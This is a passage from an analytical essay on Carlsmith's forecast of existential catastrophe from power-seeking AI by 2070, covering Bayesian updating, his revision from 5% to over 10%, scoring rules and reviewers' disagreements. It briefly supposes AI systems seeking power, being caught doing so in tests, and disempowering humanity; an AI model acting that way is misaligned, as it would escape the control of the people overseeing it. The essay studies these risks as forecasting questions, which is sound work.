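Mayo calls this "Dorling's homework problem". Once a Bayesian knows which assumption the scientists blamed, they can find credences that justify the choice. If a scientist swapped their beliefs about the theory and the auxiliary, including how well each explains the observation, the same arithmetic would lead them to blame Newton's theory instead. The method can therefore justify any allocation of blame, and Duhem's question remains as a question about which credences are correct.

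Mayo also thinks the answer of 0.003 is too confident. The evidence for the auxiliary was already lukewarm, so the astronomers could not rule out a mistake there. In Mayo's view, this was a good reason not to blame the theory, but it was not evidence that the auxiliary was false. They should have said that they did not yet know where the fault lay, and then tested the auxiliary more severely.

Dorling can reply that his result holds for a wide range of starting credences, so he did not have to choose them very carefully. The charge of working backwards from the answer also has less force against a forecast than against a history. Carlsmith published his numbers in 2021, long before anyone could know how things would stand in 2070. But Mayo is right that publishing a number early does not make it correct. The arithmetic only shows what follows from the credences a person already has.

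The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. He proposed to look only at the effect of refuting the conjunction, and to set aside anything else the observation might say for or against the theory. If h is the theory and a the auxiliary, this gives

P<sub>new</sub>(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) ÷ (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

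With Dorling's figures for the moon, Strevens's formula lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.78, and the matching calculation lowers the auxiliary's from 0.6 to 0.13. The theory's probability falls further than in Dorling's calculation because its rivals' failure no longer counts in its favor. The theory's higher starting probability now matters, because if the 0.9 and the 0.6 are swapped, the theory falls to 0.13 instead.

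Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem by assuming that an observation affects the theory only by refuting the conjunction, which they considered a far stronger assumption than it seems. Strevens answered that their main objection mischaracterised his approach. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses the formula to study how ordinary people hold on to their beliefs, and thinks exceptions to this assumption are probably rare. The case of the moon seems to be an exception, however, because astronomers also learned something about Newton's rivals from the observation, which is why the two calculations give different results.

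### If no high-impact failure comes

Nobody seems to have applied this work to Carlsmith's premises, so the calculation here is original. Suppose it is 2070. People can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, which makes the first two premises true, but there has been no high-impact failure. Let p be a person's credence in 2021 that alignment is difficult, given the first two premises, and let q be their credence in 2021 that high-impact failures will happen, given those premises and that alignment is difficult. For simplicity, assume such failures can happen only if alignment is difficult.

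The premise about high-impact failures is now false, which is clear without a formula. The forecast that all six premises would come true by 2070 is therefore false too. It is still unclear whether alignment was difficult all along and people were careful or lucky, or whether it was never that difficult.

Carlsmith's numbers are 0.40 for p and 0.65 for q. His credence in 2021 therefore divides into 0.26 for difficult alignment with high-impact failures, 0.14 for difficult alignment without them, and 0.60 for alignment that is not difficult. The 0.26 is gone. Of the 0.74 that remains, 0.14 belongs to difficult alignment, and 0.14 ÷ 0.74 is 0.19. In general the new credence is

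p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq),

which is Strevens's formula with difficult alignment as the theory and high-impact failures as the auxiliary.

| Credence that alignment is difficult (p) | Credence in failures if it is (q) | New credence that alignment is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

On his own numbers, Carlsmith would lose more than half of his confidence that alignment is difficult if no disasters had occurred by 2070. A reader who started at 95% and agreed with him about q would still be 87% confident after half a century without the disasters they had thought more likely than not. If that reader had instead been 95% sure that difficult alignment would lead to such disasters, their confidence would have fallen to about half.

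A premise can be well shielded from evidence without anyone deciding to protect it, if a person believes it strongly and it has little effect on what they expect to observe. Gershman makes the same point about beliefs in general, and argues that a strong belief's resistance to bad news follows from rational inference and need not be wishful thinking. Bayesian updating also treats all hypotheses alike, so it does not mark any of them as central.

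The high starting credence protects a claim from contrary evidence less than it appears to. Dorling recommends looking at odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, because a fall from a high probability tends to look smaller than it is. In the moon example, a scientist's confidence in the theory barely changed even when measured in odds. In the table above, the absence of failures multiplies the odds that alignment is difficult by 1 − q, whatever p was. That factor is 0.35 for both Carlsmith and the reader who started at 95%. The evidence reduced their odds by the same proportion, and the reader ended up at 87% only because they started higher. When q is 0.95, the factor is 0.05.

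Rigidity matters here too. If people learn only that there were no high-impact failures, their new credence in difficult alignment equals the credence they already had in it conditional on no such failures. Anyone who wrote down p and q in 2021 had therefore already settled how much this outcome would change their mind, though they may not have worked it out.

The assumption that failures require difficult alignment is not strictly true, since careless developers could cause a disaster even if safe systems were easy to build. But allowing a 10% chance of a high-impact failure with easy alignment only raises the 0.19 to 0.21 and the 0.87 to 0.88.

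The assumption that the first two premises are known to be true matters more. Without it, the absence of failures would also lower credence in those premises. If failures require all of the first three premises, and someone learns only that there were none by 2070, Carlsmith's credence in the timelines premise would fall from 0.65 to just under 0.60. The drop is small because failures also depend on other premises, and Carlsmith gave only about a 14% chance to the first four premises all being true. In reality, people in 2070 will know whether they can build APS systems, and will not have to infer it from the absence of failures.

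They may be less sure whether there has been a high-impact failure. For example, investigators might conclude that an ordinary software bug probably caused an enormous blackout, but leave a 10% chance that an AI system caused it by seeking power. Jeffrey's rule applies here. By the simplifying assumption above, a high-impact failure would imply that alignment is difficult, so Carlsmith's new credence that it is difficult would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.27.

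All these figures share the weakness that Fitelson and Waterman saw in Strevens's formula. By 2070 people will know much more than the number of disasters, such as how often developers caught systems seeking power during tests. If they caught it constantly, alignment may well have been difficult even though nothing terrible happened. If they looked hard and never found it, the credence should fall well below 0.19. Mayo would presumably want evidence like this before blaming either premise, and would not accept a verdict based only on people's credences in 2021.

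### Is this a hard core?

The reader who is still at 87% in 2070 behaves much like someone protecting a hard core. When their prediction failed, they kept their central claim and gave up a less central one. But one of the four tests for a hard core is that it is protected by decision, and this reader fails that test because they kept the claim on the evidence, which they judged still made it probable. Lakatos would probably not have accepted credences as an account of what scientists do in any case. He thought the probabilistic approach to knowledge had been degenerating for a long time, and Hartmann doubts that Dorling's treatment would have impressed Lakatos.

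The more practical difference is that the arithmetic protects the premise less with each failed forecast, while an adherent of a hard core is under no such pressure to revise it. Suppose the reader makes the same forecast for three successive periods, with q at 0.65 each time and each period independent of the others if alignment is difficult. Every period without a failure multiplies the odds that alignment is difficult by 0.35, so the reader's probability falls from 95% to 87%, then 70%, then 45%.

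A reader could stay confident by lowering q after each period. If they used 0.65 for the first period, 0.30 for the second and 0.10 for the third, they would finish at 81%. This might be reasonable. A quiet period is some evidence that difficult alignment doesn't easily lead to disaster, and there may be other new evidence, such as better methods for catching dangerous systems before release. But a reader who wanted to keep the premise whatever the evidence would make the same adjustments, just as Lakatos's imaginary physicist proposed that a cloud of dust was hiding the planet nobody could find.

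Asking in advance how much q would fall after a quiet period helps to tell them apart. Someone who then lowers q much further than they said, and can't point to anything else they have learned, is no longer just following the rules. One such adjustment might be a slip or a change of mood, but if it happens every time and always favours the same premise, it begins to look like the policy Lakatos described.

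## How the estimate rose from 5% to more than 10%

Within a year of publishing his 5% estimate, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%, and he later explained why at some length. New evidence about AI plays a smaller part in his explanation than one might expect.

### What Carlsmith published

In March 2022, Carlsmith told a Harvard audience that his estimate was now "something above 10%" (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). He had raised his numbers "especially for premises two through five", which are incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. He had not settled on exact new numbers, and the credences he presented were still those of April 2021.

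In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the report that put the overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He didn't change the six credences or their product of about 5%, so readers who work through the premises in that version get half his updated estimate or less.

Carlsmith appears never to have published new credences for the separate premises. In March 2023 he announced a version of the report less than half as long, for the book *Essays on Longtermism*, and described it only as a shortened edit. In October 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* still used his 2021 figures to compare his views with the lower numbers of a group of skilled forecasters.

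In November 2025, in the post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". This figure answers a different question from his earlier estimates. It has no 2070 deadline, and Carlsmith had noted in 2021 that a later date would raise his number. The original estimate also covered only AI systems that seek power, while the new wording may also include, for example, people using AI to do the damage.

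"Double-digit" could also mean any figure from 10% to 99%, so his estimate for the original claim may not have changed since 2022. He did say he had become more pessimistic. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could for building superintelligent AI safely, and he thought the plan amounted to either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us.

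### Which premises could double the total?

Without new credences from Carlsmith, one can only calculate which changes would have been large enough. The calculations here are original to this report. If one premise becomes certain and the other five keep their 2021 credences, the new product is the old one, 5.1%, divided by the 2021 credence in that premise.

| Premise treated as certain | Credence in 2021 | New product |
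|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Even if Carlsmith had become certain that people would be able to build APS systems and would have strong incentives to, his estimate would have risen only to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. To get above 10%, he had to raise his probability for at least one of the last four premises, or give more weight to routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

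The second explanation is unlikely, because he said in answer to a question at the Harvard lecture that his credence in all six premises being right was above 10%, a figure that leaves out the other routes. The premise about catastrophe cannot have contributed much either, since it started at 95%. That leaves alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment, which are all among the premises he said he had raised.

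None of them had to move very far. If Carlsmith had added ten percentage points to each of premises two to five and left the other two alone, the product would have been

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 10.4%.

A person might move a credence from 40% to 50% after a few conversations, or after a second look at the same arguments. Four such changes are enough to double the overall estimate. This makes the revision easy to understand but hard to check, because Carlsmith may not have changed his mind much about any single claim.

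### "More than 8% scared"

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith explains how he came to think the 5% was too low. He had put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 65%. Nearly all of the 5% came from futures in which such systems exist, so the risk within those futures was 5.1 ÷ 65, or about 8%. His estimate therefore implied that if he lived to see such systems, he would on average be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe.

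He then pictured a machine that is better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, followed by billions of such machines. He realised that he expected to be "very scared. More than 8% scared", rather than 92% confident. He concluded that the 8% and the 5% were both too low.

A product estimate is the overall probability a person gets by multiplying their credences in the premises. A direct estimate is the probability they give when asked about the conclusion itself. Carlsmith began with a product estimate, compared part of it with a direct estimate of how things would look once the machines existed, and decided that the direct estimate was closer to the truth. He was using a judgement about the conclusion to assess the credences that were supposed to support it.

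In the Harvard lecture, Carlsmith returned to his worry that a long list of premises pushes the total down. This too is a reason to distrust the method, and it would apply even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

Carlsmith's writing gives little support to accounts that attribute the rise to faster progress in AI. He was above 10% by March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He did not single out timelines, the premise that faster progress affects most directly, as one that had risen, and certainty about it would have brought the product only to 7.9%. He also writes in the essay that the latest language models had not surprised him much relative to his explicit beliefs, although they had surprised him at a gut level. Progress may still have contributed something. Carlsmith asks himself whether he really received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, answers "Maybe",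 and then suggests that he had simply been wrong.

### How far a credence can be expected to move

Most of the essay is about the more general question of whether Carlsmith should already have been more worried in 2021 if he could have predicted then that his worry would grow.

Carlsmith shows that a good Bayesian can sometimes predict which way their credence will move. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99% confident that your credence will rise to 100%, with a 1% chance that it will drop to zero. The small likely rise balances the large unlikely fall, since 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%. Your current credence has to equal the average of the credences you might end up with, weighted by how likely each is.

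This puts a limit on how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Let c be a person's present credence and h the chance that it will one day be at least x times as large. In the remaining cases the credence cannot be less than zero, so the average of the future credences is at least h × xc. Since that average must equal c,

h × xc ≤ c, and therefore h ≤ 1/x.

A credence has at most a one-half chance of ever doubling and at most a one-tenth chance of ever growing tenfold. These limits also cover cases in which the credence later falls back, because one can take the average at the moment it first reaches the higher figure.

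Someone whose estimate is 5% should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 10%. The chance is 50% only if the estimate falls to zero whenever it doesn't reach 10%. If it would instead end up at 3% on average in those cases, then the chance h of reaching 10% satisfies h × 10% + (1 − h) × 3% = 5%, which makes h about 29%.

Carlsmith points out that, under this limit, he should in 2021 have given his own later revision a chance of less than one half. But events with a 30% or 40% chance happen often, so a single doubling is only weak evidence that the original number was wrong. The limit is much stricter for people with extreme estimates. Carlsmith's example is Thorstad, who had once put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002% (one in five million), while doubting that such estimates made good methodological sense. Anyone with that credence should think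 they have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think they have at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

The essay also shows how a person could break these rules without noticing. Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% confident that GPT-6, then still hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far off and hard to picture, so when they consider the first case they say 20% instead of 50%, and their total comes out at 18%. Such a person might agree to sell, if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe, for $30. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them by then. When the time comes they value it at $50, and have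 to hand it over for $30. (Nobody could collect on this bet, as Carlsmith acknowledges, but it brings out the inconsistency.)

### The waterfall

Some people should expect to grow more worried even though they think everything will probably be fine. Carlsmith takes his example from Katja Grace, a researcher who discussed the essay with him. You are in a boat on a river and believe there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. You therefore put your chance of dying at 0.8 × 10%, or 8%.

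Over the next mile, there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your credence in dying will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and relax completely. The average is still 8%, so you have made no mistake, even though you can predict that you will probably become more afraid. After that, you will probably go over a small waterfall and feel much better.

Carlsmith's premises have the same structure, though he does not make this numerical comparison himself. The calculation ignores routes to catastrophe outside his list and assumes that people find out about the premises in order. On his 2021 estimates, he had a 65% chance of learning that people can build APS systems, which would raise his credence in catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.9%. He then had an 80% chance of learning that the incentives are strong, which would raise it to 9.9%. He therefore had a 52% chance of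 reaching 9.9% before finding out anything about alignment, so he could consistently have predicted that he would more likely than not see his estimate nearly double.

But this cannot be what happened, because in March 2022 nobody knew whether people would be able to build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith had not yet passed the place on the river where the sign would be, and if he had, his estimate would have risen only to 9.9%. He makes a similar point about the river: someone who sees no sign but jumps to a 50% chance of a big waterfall has either learned something surprising or didn't really believe their earlier numbers.

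The example also assumes that nobody can hear the waterfall from upstream. If a big waterfall makes more noise, you should expect to learn gradually which kind it is, and if you think it is probably small, you should expect to become calmer as you approach. Carlsmith thinks this situation is more common. Someone who puts the risk at 5% believes the danger is probably not real, and should usually expect the evidence to support that belief. He writes that his own 5% plausibly implied that the arguments for worry would come to look confused over time, and he wishes he had questioned more carefully whether he expected that.

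Carlsmith is just as critical of people worried about AI who would let evidence move them in only one direction. In 2018 he overheard one say that observations could make them more concerned, but only abstract reasoning could reassure them. He grants that the remark was casual, but objects that this is "not how it works". Someone who followed that policy would come close to protecting a hard core, because they would count no observation as evidence against the danger.

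### Is a future gut reaction evidence?

The case for revising the 5% depends on trusting a fear that Carlsmith had not yet felt, and he calls whether to do so a judgement call. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they obviously shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith still tends to side with his future self, who will have seen much more. He also thinks people have to experience some things up close before they take them in. A journalist may have accurate casualty figures, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means.

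Another example in the essay is less reassuring. In April 2023 researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town, who held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith read it, his gut feeling shifted towards believing that he lives in a computer simulation. Yet he had already been almost certain that he would someday see something like this, and a friend had told him as much months before. He concludes that his gut feeling had not reflected information he already had. But the inconsistency shows only that one of the two beliefs was wrong, so someone could equally conclude that he had reacted to a charming picture and that his earlier, calmer belief was right.

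Carlsmith's six credences conflicted with his expectation that he would be more than 8% scared. He could have resolved the conflict by keeping the credences and discounting the fear. The conflict showed that his beliefs were inconsistent, but it was not evidence about whether machines will be hard to align.

This kind of imagining can also mislead. On the 2021 credences, 32% of the futures with APS systems also have strong incentives and difficult alignment (0.80 × 0.40). In those futures, the chance of catastrophe is 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. In the other 68%, catastrophe can't happen by this route, so the average is the same 8% as before. Someone who pictures a machine that its makers can't control, and feels a 25% chance of catastrophe, hasn't contradicted the 8%, because they have pictured one of the bad futures. Carlsmith does specify that the 92% is what he would feel "in expectation",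 but a frightening machine is much easier to imagine than an average over frightening and harmless ones.

The revision is still legitimate, because someone who doesn't believe the product of his six estimates has a good reason to look at them again. Carlsmith is also willing to revise downward. He thinks that if his future self looks at such a machine and isn't afraid, that should count as evidence that he is too worried now.

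Carlsmith assigned numbers to the premises to make disagreement more productive, and a reader who disputes the 40% for alignment difficulty can say why. The drawback of relying on his sense of dread is that readers who don't share it have nothing comparable to dispute. The dread would fit a higher credence in any of premises two to six equally well. It would be more useful if it were tied to a claim, for example that people who met such systems would find it harder than they had expected to tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. That would be a reason to raise the credence in alignment difficulty in particular, and researchers could look for evidence of it in existing systems.

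Carlsmith thinks it is best to "just say oops" about his original 5%, and he does not try to present the change as the result of careful updating. In the essay he imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then thinks again and says one in 10<sup>40</sup>. It would be silly to accuse this person of an enormous unexplained update, since neither number expressed a worked-out view. Carlsmith regards his own 5% in something like this way. The rules for learning from evidence do not cover this sort of correction, so we cannot use rigidity to determine which of his conditional credences should have stayed the same.

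When Carlsmith's credences conflicted with his sense that such machines would be terrifying, he changed the credences. This bears on Lakatos's question, which Carlsmith does not raise, because that sense is close to the background picture, in which building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. The picture has no probability of its own. If he always changed the credences to fit it, whatever the evidence, the picture would begin to look protected from revision. But this is only one case, and when the skilled forecasters gave lower estimates than his, he moved "somewhat" towards them.

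### What stayed the same

In May 2022, Carlsmith left unchanged both the six credences and a footnote in the 2021 report that describes how sensitive the result was to his choices. Low-end values for all the premises gave about 1%, and high-end values gave about 40%. He doesn't list the values, but a thoughtful person might defend either of two sets that produce a similar range. For example, credences of 50%, 70%, 25%, 40%, 30% and 90% multiply to just under 1%, while 90%, 95%, 80%, 85%, 70% and 99% multiply to about 40%.

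He also tried drawing each credence at random from a range, which narrowed the spread a little because six random draws are rarely all high or all low. But he noted that this method misses some correlations. If a single mistake, such as underestimating how capable the systems will be, makes several credences too low, they all need to be raised together.

In 2021, his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By the time of the Harvard lecture, his moods varied more and could take it to 40% or higher. The new estimate of more than 10% is above the 2021 range but well inside the range of 1% to 40%. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their number depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, some of the difference between 5% and 10% may reflect what was on his mind when he wrote each figure.

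His description of the risk did not change either. In the version with the May 2022 notes, he still calls it "disturbingly substantive", the phrase he used when his estimate was 5%. This is reasonable, since a 5% chance of losing the whole future is already disturbing. But he also used the phrase while allowing that low-end values for the premises gave 1%, and a reader cannot tell from the report how low the estimate would have to go before he stopped using the phrase.

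### A revision made claim by claim

Another writer, on the Effective Altruism Forum, approached the same task differently. In 2025 they estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3.38%, based on eleven claims, any one of which, if true, would be enough to avert it. A year later they reassessed all eleven. They had become even more doubtful that AI progress would stall. They gave less credence to the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness, because increasingly capable systems had done things that the systems themselves described as wrong. They were more hopeful that people would notice and stop a dangerous system, because smaller incidents had already prompted companies and governments to respond. Their views on most of the other claims stayed about the same.

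Readers can dispute each of these changes separately, which they cannot do with Carlsmith's. One of these changes also went against the overall trend, as one would expect from someone judging each claim on its merits.

But the changes to the claims raised the product only slightly, from 37.5% to 42.2%. The final estimate rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because the writer changed how they adjusted the product for the possibility that their whole way of thinking was mistaken. In 2025 they divided it by more than ten. In 2026 they decided that most of their reasons for doing so had been bad, and instead took a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to a 0.88% forecast by people with good forecasting records and 40% to their own 42.2%. With the old adjustment, the revised claims would have given only about 4%.

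## Whether each premise is a separate bet

Carlsmith did not make clear how much he had changed his mind about each premise, but events could still show which of his 2021 credences were badly off. If they can show this for one premise at a time, the argument looks more like six public bets than a research programme with a hard core.

### The case that nothing is protected

When astronomers found Uranus away from its predicted position, they had to decide which of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong. Carlsmith's premises, however, are themselves predictions. Suppose the first three come true, but misaligned systems have done only $50 billion of damage by the end of 2070. The premise about high-impact failures is then false, and changing another assumption can't make it true.

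A false premise would also take away most of the argument's force. Carlsmith put about 5% on all six premises being true and would have added a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe, for a total of 6% or 7%. If he learned that at least one premise was false, only the other routes would remain, and his credence would fall to between 1% and 2%. Newtonians did not lose confidence in their theory to a comparable degree when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit.

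He also tried to make his numbers reflect doubts about the argument as a whole. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it. Someone protecting a hard core would have little reason to allow for such doubts.

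On this evidence, the premises fail the first two tests for a hard core. Carlsmith did not decide to keep any of them whatever happened, and he published in advance what would make each one false.

### Bets that never take place

A bet tests a credence only if somebody settles it, and most of these bets will probably never be settled. The cricket fan who sees an 80% chance of a cancellation if it rains could pay 80p, a fair price by that estimate, for a ticket that pays £1 if the umpires call off the match, with a refund if the day is dry. If Saturday is dry, the seller returns the 80p, and neither of them learns whether the price was sensible.

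Every premise after timelines is a bet of this kind. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the bet on timelines was certain to go ahead, while the bet on incentives had a 65% chance of going ahead, alignment difficulty 52%, high-impact failures 21%, disempowerment 14% and catastrophe 5%. These probabilities sum to about 2.6, so he should have expected two or three of his six premises to be tested. His highest credence, the 95% for catastrophe, was the least likely to be tested.

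The 2070 deadline also affects the two sides of a bet differently. If someone builds an APS system in 2035, the premise about timelines has come true and the sceptic loses then, but if nobody does, the sceptic has to wait until the end of 2070 to win. The same is true of the premises about high-impact failures and disempowerment, although if disempowerment happened, there might be nobody left in a position to record the result. A sceptic should grow more confident as the years pass without these events, but no event could settle the bets early in the sceptic's favour.

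Carlsmith encourages others to write more exact versions of his vague premises, but warns that an overly precise version can leave out scenarios that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give an example of what can go wrong in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence before 2040. To make the question decidable, Metaculus defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but think exam success reveals so little about what AI can do in the world that the forecast hardly matters for policy.

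### What a single outcome can show

Suppose the bet on alignment difficulty does go ahead and everyone agrees on the result. Carlsmith gave the premise 40%, and neither outcome would refute that estimate, because a single event can refute only a credence of 0 or 1.

It can still give one forecaster a better score than another. A scoring rule turns a credence and an outcome into a penalty. For a credence p in a claim, two common rules are:

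- **Brier score:** (1 − p)² if the claim is true, p² if it is false.
- **Logarithmic score:** −ln(p) if the claim is true, −ln(1 − p) if it is false.

Both are proper, which means forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose Carlsmith believes 40% and reports r. His expected Brier penalty is 0.4 × (1 − r)² + 0.6 × r², which is lowest at r = 0.4, where it is 0.24. Reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 0 would raise it to 0.40. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between the report and the outcome, its expected value would be 0.4 × (1 − r) + 0.6 × r, which is lowest at r = 0, so he would minimise it by claiming a certainty he does not have.

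Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 75%. Thorstad, another reviewer, gave it 0.1%. The table shows the penalties each would receive.

| Forecaster | Credence | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
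| Carlsmith | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If the premise turns out to be true, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome 750 times the probability Thorstad did (0.75 ÷ 0.001). A reader who had thought Thorstad's estimate 100 times as likely to be right as Kokotajlo's should then think Kokotajlo's 7.5 times as likely to be right as Thorstad's. If the premise turns out to be false, the outcome favours Thorstad by only 4 to 1 (0.999 ÷ 0.25). A true premise would be stronger evidence against Thorstad than a false one would be against Kokotajlo, because 0.1% is a much more extreme estimate than 75%.

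The logarithmic score also suits a chain of premises. The probability of the chain is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so scoring the premises one at a time gives the same total as scoring the whole chain. If the first three premises came true, Kokotajlo's lead over Thorstad would be the product of one factor for each premise, 1.03 × 4.5 × 750, or about 3,500 to 1. A bet that never goes ahead adds nothing to either person's score.

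None of this would show that Kokotajlo had good reasons, because he might have been lucky. The usual way to check is to take many forecasts and see whether about three quarters of the things the forecaster called 75% likely came true, but this premise gives us only one forecast.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Ten named and two anonymous reviewers gave their own credences, in percentages. The last column is each reviewer's stated overall estimate, which may not equal the product of the other columns.

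| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
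| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not use Carlsmith's list of premises. Assuming only that the timelines premise was true, he gave a 95% probability to something like the alignment difficulty premise. He also gave a 95% probability to catastrophe if both were true.

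The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest. To see where such a gap comes from, compare Kokotajlo with Thorstad, who both answered on every premise. The products of their credences differ by a factor of about two million:

1.03 (timelines) × 4.5 (incentives) × 750 (alignment difficulty) × 3 (high-impact failures) × 190 (disempowerment) × 1 (catastrophe).

Thorstad and Kokotajlo agreed almost exactly about when people will be able to build APS systems and how bad it would be to lose control to them. Nearly all of the gap between their estimates comes from alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that humanity would be permanently disempowered. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and thought the world could fail to get a useful warning in many ways.

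The pattern is different when the most extreme estimates are left out. Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times that of Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, but no single premise explains the gap. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5, disempowerment 3.2, timelines 2.6, high-impact failures 1.8, catastrophe 1.3 and incentives 1.1. The gap is large because Garfinkel was moderately more doubtful about every premise and these differences multiply.

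The philosopher David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, so their totals alone would suggest that they agreed. But Wallace gave timelines only 10% and high-impact failures 95%, while the reviewer gave timelines 90% and high-impact failures 10%, being optimistic that warning shots would prompt people to fix the problem in time. If people build APS systems by 2070, that would favour the reviewer's estimate over Wallace's by 9 to 1. If high-impact failures then follow, that would favour Wallace's by 9.5 to 1.

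Wallace may never face that second test, though, because by his own estimates there is only a 2.4% chance that the first three premises all come true. The less likely a reviewer thinks the early premises are, the lower the chance, by their own estimates, that events will test the probabilities they gave for the later ones.

### Superforecasters on the six premises

In 2023 the company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to its superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the review and some other forecasts. The superforecasters first worked alone, completing nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. The company reopened the questions in May and took the median of everyone's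 last forecast.

The two right-hand columns below show how strongly each outcome would favour one side over the other.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | If true, favours | If false, favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | superforecasters, 1.2 to 1 | Carlsmith, 1.8 to 1 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | superforecasters, 1.1 to 1 | Carlsmith, 2 to 1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | superforecasters, 1.5 to 1 | Carlsmith, 1.4 to 1 |
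| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | Carlsmith, 2.6 to 1 | superforecasters, 2.1 to 1 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | Carlsmith, 8 to 1 | superforecasters, 1.6 to 1 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Carlsmith, 2.4 to 1 | superforecasters, 12 to 1 |

Their median for the whole chain was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's figure, but they gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than he did. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that safe systems would be much harder to build, but also much more likely that the world would cope if they were.

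A reader deciding whom to believe would therefore learn little from the first three bets, where the credences are close. The bets on high-impact failures and disempowerment would be much more useful, but each side thought the disempowerment bet was unlikely to go ahead (14% on Carlsmith's numbers, 10% on the superforecasters'). The premise about catastrophe has the largest ratio in the table, but no observation could straightforwardly settle it, because it depends partly on what makes a future valuable.

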